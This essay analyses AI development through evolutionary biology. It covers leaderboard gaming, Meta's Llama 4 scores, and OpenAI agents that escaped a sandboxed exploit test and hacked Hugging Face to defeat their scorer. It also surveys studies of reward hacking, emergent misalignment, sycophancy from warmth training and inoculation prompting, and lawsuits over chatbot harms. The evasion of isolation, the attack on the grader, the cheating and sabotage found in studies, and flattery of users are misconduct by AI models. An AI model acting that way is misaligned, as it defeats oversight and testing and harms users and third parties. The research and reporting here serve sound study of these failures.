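Chatbot Arena turns its users' votes on anonymous answers into a ranking. Each model gets a rating R, and on the usual scale the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on two million of these contests and found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the weeks before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and Google had 10 between January and March.

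Choosing the highest of several scores inflates the result because every score is partly luck. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, and they tested this by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

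The researchers then entered two different versions, both serious candidates for release. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. By the formula, a model with a 38-point lead wins only about 55% of direct contests, so a slight preference among voters can move a model nine places. Some of the gap may have been luck. The simulations are less useful because the paper puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

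These results suggest that a leaderboard can affect which model a developer releases. Singh and colleagues note that developers commonly finish training with several candidates of similar overall quality, and that a clear lead on a leaderboard can settle the choice. But if the winner was just lucky, it has no special trait to pass on. Reusing its data and methods will not, on average, make the next model do better, just as breeding from the heaviest of several genetically identical animals will not produce heavier offspring.

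When a version wins because voters like its style, however, the developer can reproduce that style. Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures containing different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test designed to resemble the Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. Tuning a model to a test clearly brought an early gain here, but a lack of improvement on other tasks is not a later harm.

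### What Llama 4 cost Meta

When Meta launched Llama 4, it advertised an Arena score that put its Maverick model in second place. That score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked far lower once Arena users had voted on it.

The Decoder reports that the problem became known almost immediately. Yann LeCun, who was leaving Meta at the time after more than a decade as one of its leading AI scientists, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the company's generative AI organisation.

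If LeCun is right, the people who gamed the tests faced serious consequences, and Meta presumably became less likely to keep using their methods. But the case fits antagonistic pleiotropy poorly. The trouble began within days of the launch, before most customers had decided whether to use the model. More importantly, the version that disappointed people was not the tuned version that had won the votes, so no single disposition produced both the benefit and the harm.

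Only Meta's practice of entering special versions of its models was both rewarded early and harmful later. One could treat that practice as the gene, but it would still be unclear how much of the harm it caused. Windows Central reports that LeCun blamed Llama 4's failure on Zuckerberg's pressure to develop AI too quickly. A rushed and disappointing model might have brought down the team even with honest scores, and the disappointment might have been the reason for fudging them.

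### The break-in at Hugging Face

A much more serious incident followed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. The agents were supposed to work separately, on virtual computers cut off from the internet. But many found ways to exchange messages, get online and break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

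OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

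According to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*, OpenAI's first account, in July, was that the models were looking for solutions to the test. METR concluded in August that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. They had quickly found a shortcut to the hidden data, but they had also read the published description of ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw. They hoped Hugging Face's systems would reveal how the check worked, so that they could get round it.

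METR found that 97 of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time had expressed interest in the scorer. Of the 100, 89 were also looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, so most had both motives. An AI model classified the agents, and METR did not have time to check its classifications in detail.

The break-in was an attempt to game the test, but it gained the agents nothing because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to defeat. If reward explains the break-in, the reward must have come earlier, in training.

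OpenAI took the internal model out of use and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the work on safeguards had brought significant cost and delays to its research. It also began to change its training so that graders would judge how a model completed a task as well as whether it did.

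These measures make the disposition less likely to pass to later models, as a late harm must do to fit the theory. Neither the evidence on flattery nor the court cases about invented precedents showed such a direct effect on what developers train next. But the effect was uneven, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack and remained in public use.

Whether the cost came late depends on whether selection means the training of one model or OpenAI's choices about later ones. The internal model had been in training during May and June, and the break-in could not undo rewards it had already received. But OpenAI had not built that model for release and could still change how it trained the next ones, so much of the selection was still to come. The problem was also visible well before July. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and an internal team noticed unauthorised messages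 and internet access later that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them. Part of the delay therefore came from how OpenAI handled the evidence rather than from the disposition itself.

### Did earlier rewards cause the break-in?

The claim that the models attacked Hugging Face because training had rewarded them for gaming tests is an inference. The best evidence for it comes from OpenAI, which reviewed a training run that had contributed to the internal model. OpenAI found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files or for the code that graded the task, had become more common during the run. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI says "may have contributed" to the use of similar techniques in the ExploitGym test.

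That is suggestive, because the reward came first and the later conduct resembled the behaviour it had rewarded. But many other things changed during the same run, so the evidence is closer to a correlation than to an experiment that changes a single gene. METR could not check whether the reward caused the conduct, because the agreed scope of its investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that, after OpenAI first disclosed the incident, METR called for investigations into how training and deployment conditions produce the motives behind such misconduct.

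The alternative explanation is that a very capable model was given a badly designed test with too few safeguards. Each part of this has good evidence. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

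The agents behind most of the activity were also using exceptionally high reasoning effort, which gave them more chances to try risky strategies. OpenAI had not applied the protections it uses for its public products. It later measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that using ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold.

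The hundredfold difference shows that the setting mattered. The models may still have learned a disposition to cheat, because a disposition, like Williams's bone gene, may cause harm only in certain surroundings. A habit of attacking the scorer might stay hidden while a model has solvable tasks and clear instructions, then appear when it has neither. The setting also doesn't explain why most agents on the board joined the attack when they could have given up on the impossible task. A few declined to join and described the activity as unethical in their reasoning.

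Another possibility is that training rewarded persistence. A model that keeps trying after twenty failures will solve more hard problems honestly, so developers have good reason to reward persistence. But it could be dangerous when no honest solution exists. If this explains the break-in, persistence may well have been rewarded early and harmful later, but the reward was for solving problems legitimately, not for gaming tests. OpenAI similarly believes that the unauthorised communication on the message board grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together.

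An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding successful cheating in only one. A third copy, with some unrelated change to its rewards, would serve as a control, like Delaney's randomly chosen yeast strains. All three copies would then attempt impossible tasks in a secure replica of the ExploitGym test, with the same reasoning effort and the same reduced safeguards. If the copy rewarded for cheating attacked the scorer much more often than the other two, the earlier rewards would be a cause, and researchers could then ask whether they also encourage misconduct unrelated to tests. If all three attacked it equally often, capability and the test setting would be enough to explain what happened.

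## Do the early gain and the late cost have one cause?

We could test how far the effects of a single reward reach by rewarding cheating in one copy of a model but not in another. The answer would determine whether pleiotropy is the right word. If a model's popular trait and its later harm merely appeared in the same update, they are two traits, and the developer could remove one and keep the other.

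Suppose a tutoring chatbot becomes more popular after an update, and teachers later notice that it overlooks mistakes in homework. It may be popular because it praises everything, mistakes included. Or pupils may like its friendlier tone, and the same training happened to shorten its answers, leaving less room for corrections. Or it may overlook mistakes only in photographs of handwriting, which nobody tested.

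Indiscriminate praise would be a case of antagonistic pleiotropy, because the disposition that made the chatbot popular with pupils also does the harm. The shorter answers are closer to genetic linkage, in which a harmful gene can spread with a useful one because the two lie close together on a chromosome and are usually inherited together. The trouble with handwriting resembles mutation accumulation, since it persists without having helped anyone. A developer could distinguish these causes by fixing one fault at a time and tracking the chatbot's popularity.

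| Cause of the overlooked mistakes | Counterpart in biology | Popularity after fixing that cause alone |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for everything | antagonistic pleiotropy | falls |
| Shorter answers | linkage | unchanged, unless pupils liked the brevity |
| Trouble reading handwriting | mutation accumulation | unchanged |

### Five models trained to be warm

Warmth is a good trait to test because developers want it and it doesn't sound like a fault. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started with 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies to be more empathetic, informal and validating without changing the meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the resulting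 models seemed warmer.

The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. The warm models' error rates were higher on all four tests, by between 4.9 percentage points (general knowledge) and 8.6 points (medicine). The gap also depended on what else the user wrote.

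| User's message | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question with admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions. The finding most relevant to flattery is that warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's wrong belief, although the researchers had trained them only to change their style.

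Several checks make other explanations less likely. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smaller Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but this explains little of the increase in errors, which fell only from 7.4 to 7.0 points after allowing for length.

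The most useful check resembles Delaney's comparison with random yeast deletions. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so changing a model's style does not necessarily make it less accurate. In the last check, the researchers used the system prompt to ask three models to be warm, without changing their weights. Errors rose again, but the increase was smaller and less consistent.

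The system prompt result suggests that the models already associated warmth with deferring to the user. Ibrahim and colleagues propose that models may have learned this association from text written by people, who often soften hard truths for a friend in distress. Another possible explanation they give is that human raters reward warmth over correctness.

The experiment shows that training for warmth causes errors, but it doesn't show that warmth is a single disposition. The rewritten replies combined empathy with informality and validation, and perhaps only the validation caused the errors, which would be closer to linkage than to pleiotropy. The researchers also didn't measure whether users preferred the warm models to the originals, so evidence for the early gain has to come from other studies. The errors appear immediately, but the harm could come later, because a developer relying on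 the standard tests of knowledge and mathematics would probably miss them before release.

### From cheating to wider misconduct

Training a model on one bad habit can affect much more than that habit. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code. Some of the models then argued for enslaving humans, a subject unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. The experiment shows that one change can have many effects, but it doesn't include an early gain, because users have no reason to prefer insecure code.

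In Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's real training tasks, where those cheats earned a reward. The model learned to cheat. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues note in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that other misconduct, including attempts to sabotage safety research, appeared at about the same point in training as the cheating.

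The Anthropic team weakened this spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat and collected the reward, but it was less likely to misbehave elsewhere. So cheating alone does not explain the wider misconduct. A plausible explanation is that a model learns to break rules in general when it cheats against its instructions, and permission makes this less likely because cheating no longer goes against them.

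This means the wider misconduct is probably not an unavoidable consequence of the reward. It can still count as antagonistic pleiotropy, as *daf-2* does even though its effects can be separated. A developer that rewards cheating without noticing won't have told the model that cheating is allowed, and in that setting the same reward produces both the early gain and the wider misconduct.

Other researchers have only partly reproduced the spread. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models, two Olmo models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. When the prompts described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most training settings. When the models knew about the cheats only from documents, only the two Olmo models learned to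 cheat.

In the document experiment, the highest rate of wider misconduct, averaged over six tests, was 12.8%, for a run of the smaller Olmo model. Nearly all of this came from one test, in which the model could frame a colleague and did so 65% of the time. Its average over the other five was only about 2.4%. A comparison model given the same training but no opportunity to cheat also drifted slightly towards misconduct, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from cheating.

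Golechha and colleagues found a second possible cause. In two of the four models, training on the documents alone increased misconduct, before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had not seen this in its own model. Golechha and colleagues also tried prompts that presented cheating as acceptable in one model, but these did not clearly help. The highest rates of misconduct on two tests came from runs that used such prompts.

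Evidence from inside the models favours a common cause more strongly. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), several studies traced emergent misalignment to a single direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers can strengthen or weaken the misaligned behaviour by adjusting the activations along that direction. A single internal cause with many outward effects is close to what biologists mean by pleiotropy. But finding such a direction in broadly misaligned models doesn't show that rewarding a model for cheating will always produce one, and the mixed results with open models suggest that it often won't.

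### Good effects can spread too

If training on bad behaviour can make a model worse in unrelated ways, training on good behaviour might make it better in unrelated ways too. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by replacing 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that called for good judgment. The scoring system rewarded 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. They trained a comparison model on the usual data alone, with the same amount of computing power.

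The model with the new data did better on 44 of 53 tests that the researchers had not used in training, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and there was a significant decline on three. In a narrower experiment where the new conversations were all about health, the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On programming tasks that could not be solved honestly, its score for avoiding cheats rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

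A further comparison showed that the new conversations alone were not enough to produce the improvement. The researchers kept those conversations but rewarded ordinary helpfulness and obedience to instructions. This model showed no significant improvement on ten representative tests, whereas the one rewarded for the beneficial traits improved significantly on seven of them.

These results are evidence for pleiotropy without antagonism, because one kind of reward had many effects and most of them were good. The model also gained 4.7 points on a graduate-level science test and 7.1 on a software engineering test. One drawback was that refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, which users might notice. The researchers did not report whether users liked the model more or less.

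The same paper also gives a reason not to treat good behaviour as one trait. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different tests of good behaviour were only weakly correlated, averaging about 0.11 on a scale where 1 means the tests rank the models identically. A model that flatters less than its predecessor may therefore cheat more. Jagadeesh and colleagues found more shared structure than chance would produce, but most variation was specific to particular tests or groups of tests.

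Williams's theory doesn't require most side effects to be harmful. A gene that helps at every age spreads until every animal has it, and one that harms the young disappears. Lasting trade-offs come from genes that help early in life and harm later. Similarly, a developer will readily keep training that improves everything it measures. The decision is harder for traits such as warmth, where the benefit appears in one kind of test and the harm in another.

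### Faults that no test reached

Some failures probably never earned a reward. In August 2025 OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, a post about users in mental or emotional distress. A press report on the post, *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, quotes the company's admission that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages. The report also describes a lawsuit over the death of a teenager who had talked with ChatGPT at length.

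Such a failure resembles mutation accumulation because selection rarely acts on it. Much of a model's training and testing uses short exchanges, which take less work to produce and grade. A model can behave well in all of them and still fail at the two-hundredth message, so the fault can persist even if no rater ever preferred the bad answer.

Testing can miss rare faults much as it misses late ones. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000. A developer that tests 1,000 typical conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, and needs about 30,000 for a 95% chance. If users then have 100 million conversations with the model, the fault will appear about 10,000 times. Testers can find it much sooner by choosing long or distressing conversations, but only if they suspect that the fault occurs in them.

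The weakening of safeguards in long conversations may be partly a late effect of flattery. A model rewarded for agreeing with users might resist an unsafe request at first and give way after repeated pressure, as the hard flatterer in Naveed and Fain's experiment gave up correct answers. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model, reward agreement in only one, and compare how quickly their safeguards weaken over long conversations. OpenAI's statement gives no such results, so an untested fault is the simpler explanation but not an established one.

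A similar problem arose with an internal OpenAI model that could work on its own for very long periods. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that staff had seen unwanted behaviour that its pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had observed, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. Training may have rewarded this behaviour even though the tests missed it, because a model trained to persist for days may have earned rewards for the same habits that later caused trouble.

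### Why the cause changes the repair

Wider testing can be enough for a fault that selection never reached, because once the developer can see the fault, it can train against it without giving up anything that users or benchmarks rewarded. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI announced updates that help the model notice risk emerging gradually over a conversation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* reports gains in safe responses of 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and 52% in cases involving harm to others. These are OpenAI's own figures. They came nearly nine months after it acknowledged the problem, so even a known fault with no obvious reward behind it can take a while to repair.

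Removing a disposition that training rewards requires changing the reward. Otherwise training will keep producing it, even if the developer corrects one version of the model or tells the model not to do it. In experiments by Golechha and colleagues, models learned to cheat despite instructions not to, because cheating still earned points. In several long runs, a model's reward collapsed almost to zero, and with further training it learned to cheat again, more reliably than before. The researchers don't know why the collapse happened, but one would expect cheating to return as long as training still rewarded it.

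OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a less serious example, in which ChatGPT's models came to mention goblins often. While training the "Nerdy" personality it offered users, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about creatures. One goblin in an answer could be charming, but the mentions became more frequent over several generations of models, until employees complained.

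The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without it. The habit also spread to ChatGPT's other modes through a feedback loop in training. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the faulty reward.

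The stakes were trivial, but the goblin habit meets the four conditions for a true case better than flattery does. The same habit was rewarded in training and later annoyed people. It passed to newer models before the annoyance led OpenAI to act, and OpenAI's response made the habit less likely to persist. The diagnosis is OpenAI's own, but it is convincing because the goblins were concentrated in the one personality whose training rewarded them.

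If a developer mistakes a rewarded trait for an untested fault, it will add a test, correct the current model, and probably meet the problem again in the next one. A developer that makes the opposite mistake may waste effort weakening a useful reward that had nothing to do with the fault. To help avoid both mistakes, the developer could fix the fault in a copy of the model and check whether its early scores fall. The published figures on the repair to long conversations cover safety but not whether users rated the repaired model lower.

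### Can a developer keep the gain without the cost?

Telling a model during training that a cheat is acceptable works rather like Williams's suppressor genes, which reduce the late harm but keep the early benefit. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* on models that learn from examples instead of rewards. They added a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and left it out of the test prompts.

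In one experiment, researchers trained a model on programming solutions that all cheated by passing the visible test without solving the problem. When they added an instruction to write code that would pass only that test, the trained model cheated less than one trained on the same solutions without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also wrote more correct solutions than before training, presumably because the examples still taught it to follow instructions and write proper code. The method probably works because the model needs to change less to produce a cheating answer when the prompt already asks for one, so the habit doesn't carry over to ordinary prompts.

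The method also reduced flattery, but less reliably. Wichers and colleagues trained a small model on maths problems in which the user was always right and the model always agreed. The model then began agreeing with users who were wrong. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this tendency, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Most of the instructions that worked also slightly reduced the model's accuracy on the kind of problem it had trained on.

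Asking for praise during training made the finished model praise users less, but mostly did not stop it agreeing with their mistakes. So praise and agreement can change separately. If users like being praised, a developer may be able to keep some encouragement while training the model to correct errors. The experiment did not test whether users would still like the model as much.

Suppression can also leave the harmful tendency in place. A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025), repeated the insecure code experiment with this method. The models rarely misbehaved under ordinary conditions, but a system prompt telling them they were evil easily brought the misconduct back. Prompts that merely mentioned writing code, including one about secure code, also brought it back to some extent. *Inoculation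 Adapters* (2026) reports another weakness. Safety-trained models often refuse when prompted to show the unwanted behaviour, and prompts that fail to bring it out tend to protect less well.

Nobody has yet shown that a developer can keep all of a warm model's appeal and avoid the extra errors. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. To judge the results, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, offer a rule that counts an answer as flattery only if the user signalled a belief or preference, the model shifted towards it, and the shift made the answer less truthful or less well reasoned. By that rule, a model can comfort someone who is sad about a diagnosis and still correct her mistaken beliefs about the treatment.

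The rule has been tested only in a 48-item pilot, which does not measure appeal. A developer would need to compare the repaired model with the original on users' ratings as well as accuracy. If users preferred the original, the repair would have an early disadvantage, and a developer that chose models mainly by those ratings would probably discard it.

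## Who pays the late cost?

A developer has little reason to prefer a repaired but less popular model unless the original would later harm the developer. In Williams's theory, the animal that carries a gene suffers its late effects. A gene that hardens an animal's bones also stiffens its arteries later, so the animal leaves fewer offspring. When a chatbot gives bad advice, by contrast, most of the harm falls on people other than the developer.

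Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people outside the decision that caused it. A factory may save money by dumping waste in a river while the fishermen downstream lose their catch. Similarly, suppose a gene helps a frog leave 4% more offspring but later makes it foul the pond, and the dirty water reduces every frog's offspring by 10%. Selection depends on the ratio of carriers' offspring to other frogs' offspring, which is (1.04 × 0.9) / (1.00 × 0.9) = 1.04. The harm cancels out, so the gene spreads while the population shrinks. If the dirty water hurt only the carriers, the ratio would be (1.04 × 0.9) / 1.00 = 0.936 and the gene would die out.

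The pond gene is therefore not a case of antagonistic pleiotropy, although kinship complicates this. If the frogs nearest a carrier tend to be its relatives, many of them also have the gene, and the harm falls more heavily on carriers than on other frogs. A developer's models can be related in a similar way when they are built with the same data and scoring systems. If a scandal about one chatbot hurts sales of these other models, part of the harm falls on models with the same disposition.

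An AI developer may bear only part of the harm a disposition causes. Suppose the invented update has a 4% early gain, and two of the ten decisions about its future remain when the problems emerge. If the developer bore all the harm, the update's remaining chances would fall by 30%, W would be 0.978, and the disposition would become less common. If the developer bore only half, those chances would fall by 15%, W would be 1.04 × 0.97, or about 1.009, and the disposition would spread. The developer has to bear nearly two-thirds of the harm before the disposition becomes less common.

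### Where the cost can fall

| Who bears the cost | Example | Effect on selection for the trait |
|---|---|---|
| The user | follows dangerous medical advice | none, unless the user leaves, complains or sues |
| A third party | a deluded user attacks a relative | none, unless someone makes the developer pay or change |
| The model version | the developer withdraws it | direct, but brief if the next version has the same trait |
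| The developer | pays damages or loses customers | strong, if it connects the loss with the trait |
| Rival developers | people stop trusting any chatbot | protects the trait, because models without it suffer too |

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that his estate is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. The executor of her estate is suing separately. Soelberg could have closed the chatbot, but his mother was a third party who had no part in the conversations.

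A trait that was rewarded early can also lead to the model version itself being withdrawn later. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, which critics had called overly agreeable, from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The same outlet gives low usage as the reason in *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuit as Texas Couple Alleges ChatGPT Role*, so the removal may not have been selection against flattery. If most users had moved to newer versions of ChatGPT, OpenAI kept them as customers.

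The harm can also continue after a model is withdrawn. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died the day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o. Her parents sued eight months later, alleging that the model had coached her to stop taking her medication. OpenAI replied that she had used a model it had since discontinued, and it responded similarly in the case of a Texas teenager who died of an overdose. A suit now comes too late to affect whether OpenAI keeps GPT-4o, but it can still influence how the company trains later models.

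### The families' lawsuits

These lawsuits are largely about who should bear the cost. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, they claim that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denied the allegations and argued that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm. If the courts accept that argument, the family will continue to bear the cost, but some of it will shift to OpenAI if they find that ChatGPT was a defective product.

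*Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a legal analysis, concludes that courts may treat a chatbot as a product under liability law, based on *Garcia*, an earlier case against the chatbot company Character.AI. In January 2026, Character.AI agreed to settle several suits over teenagers' mental health, according to the website AI Productivity, which notes that a settlement sets no precedent. Other developers therefore get only a rough idea of what they might have to pay, while the company that settles bears the cost.

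In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI so that one court would handle them together. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Five of the eight cases that their lawyers described in the motion for coordination are wrongful-death claims, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

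According to AI Productivity, one of the plaintiffs' central claims is that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". This claim matters most for the analogy because, if the plaintiffs prove it and win damages on it, those damages will be for sycophancy in particular, and OpenAI will know which disposition to change.

In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal suit by Soelberg's estate, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. He ruled that the related state cases would not resolve all of its claims. He did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible for the deaths.

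It is harder to make a developer pay for harm to third parties, because the victims were not its customers. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that families are suing over the February 2026 shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and that OpenAI told the court in November it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a credible threat. A week later, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the company had asked another court to dismiss suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. If OpenAI wins both arguments, the costs of these harms will remain externalities unless another claim succeeds.

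Courts can also protect a third party at almost no cost to the developer. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked. OpenAI had already suspended it after learning of the situation. The order may have mattered a great deal to her, but losing one user gives OpenAI no reason to change how it trains a model.

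An argument from Wan's parents bears on why some costs return more reliably than others. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour do not let users override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, while the guidance on medical advice has less authority. The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI could have protected Wan with an equally firm rule.

Copyright owners can recognise their own text in an answer and often have the money to sue, while a bereaved family has to find the conversation and prove that it contributed to the death. This difference may have influenced the rules, but OpenAI also had a reason to be more flexible about medicine. It says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, and a strict ban would deprive many of them of useful answers.

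### State lawsuits and the price of flattery

Ten American states had sued OpenAI by late November 2026. Florida was first, in June, and eight more filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these eight states describe flattery as a way to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. This is close to a claim of antagonistic pleiotropy, since it attributes ChatGPT's appeal and its harm to the same trait. But it is an allegation, and the experiments on flattery support the link with early approval better than the link with dependency.

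Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November, asking for at least $2.035 billion plus civil penalties. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026), which criticizes the suit, quotes its phrase "sycophantic responses calculated to tell users exactly what they want to hear". Oregon reportedly based the sum on how many of its children use ChatGPT or have access to it. Less flattery might make OpenAI less likely to lose, but it would not directly reduce the number of children counted.

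The states also complain about age checks, children's data, medical advice and agents that break into computers. Even the evidence about conversations is mixed. Oregon cites tests in which a version of ChatGPT for teenagers offered no source of help in 25% of more than 200 exchanges that called for a crisis response. That could be an untested fault unrelated to flattery. A large award covering all these complaints would hurt OpenAI, but the company couldn't tell from it how much each trait had cost.

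Some of the remedies would do more to change the product. According to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), the eight states want court orders forcing OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works. They also want to recover profits made from young users who were harmed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), which would take back part of the early gain. As of mid-October, Geo News reported, no court had established the allegations.

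Even a penalty of billions may not deter a developer. Suppose a company expects flattery to earn it $3 billion and sees a 30% chance of a $2 billion penalty. The expected penalty is $600 million, which leaves an expected profit of $2.4 billion. The company could treat the penalty as a cost of doing business and keep the trait. At the same 30% chance, the penalty would have to reach $10 billion to remove the expected profit.

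States have won sums that large from technology companies. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and adopt new safety measures in a settlement over harm to young people on Facebook and Instagram. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. OpenAI has also said it wants policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

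An industry-wide policy discourages flattery if it charges each developer according to how much its own models flatter. A developer with an honest model then has less to fear from a rival that gains users by flattering them. A fee that is the same for every developer, however its models behave, doesn't select against flattery because it puts no developer at a disadvantage to the others.

### The federal inquiry and insurance

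The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the inquiry opened in the summer. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, citing Reuters, reports that the agency was expected to demand information and executives' testimony. The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, so the break-in cannot have been the original reason for it.

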